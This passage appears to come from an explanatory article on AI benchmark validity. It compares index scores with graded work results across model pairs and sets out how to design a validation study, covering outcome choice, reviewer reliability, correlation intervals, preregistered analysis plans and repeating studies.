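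Models that tied or nearly tied on the index have sometimes also performed about equally on work tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index in October, and both scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's figures. In Epoch's October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were two points apart on the index and level on the graded work. The pair with the 17-point gap in November is the exception, but three pairs are far too few to estimate how often the index is misleading. Overall, the evidence suggests that benchmarks are more useful for identifying large differences, such as those between generations of models, than for choosing between close competitors or predicting a success rate.

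### How to run a validation study

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a four-step procedure from psychological testing. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw from a score, list the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. The conclusion "This model is good at medicine" is too vague to test. A more testable conclusion is "Patients who use this model will choose the right level of care more often than patients who search the web", which specifies an outcome, a group of people and a comparison.

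Researchers should choose an outcome as close as possible to what users or the public want, and they must measure it independently of the benchmark. For an assistant, that usually means comparing people who have access to it with people who don't, as in the medical trial. If the same language model judges both the benchmark and the deployed outputs, its biases alone can create a correlation between the two. The attenuation formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated.

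Next, the researchers need to know how reliable the outcome is. They can find out by having several people judge some of the same cases, and by including work of known quality, as METR did. In the example at the start, averaging the judgments of four independent reviewers instead of using one would raise the outcome's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the observed correlation from 0.57 to 0.72.

The number of models limits the precision of the correlation, however many tasks each model attempts. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.57 has a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.88. With 50, the interval is 0.35 to 0.73. Correcting for attenuation widens the interval, and with ten models its upper end rises to 1.4, which is impossible for a correlation. Researchers should therefore report the observed correlation beside the corrected one. A company with only two or three candidate models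 can't estimate a useful correlation and would learn more from trying each model on a random sample of its own work.

Fixing the analysis in advance keeps researchers from choosing the one that gives the result they want. Zhu predicted in the plan that adjusting for release date would lower the main factor's share of the common variance by at least 15 percentage points. The drop was 14.9 points, and Zhu reported the prediction as not met. But the plan didn't specify a prediction method for the other test, and that test's result depended on the method. A good plan specifies the outcome, the models, the statistical method, the rule for missing data and the smallest difference that would change a decision.

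The study also needs repeating when the model, its supporting software or its users change. For example, a conversion from index points to work quality based on Epoch's October results would have been wrong for at least one of the two leading models in November. Keeping some tasks the same allows results to be compared over time, and adding new ones guards against leaks. The reviewers need checking too, because their standards may shift. METR expects such a shift in open-source software as agents write and review more of the code. Having reviewers judge a few old patches again in each round would show how far their standards had moved.
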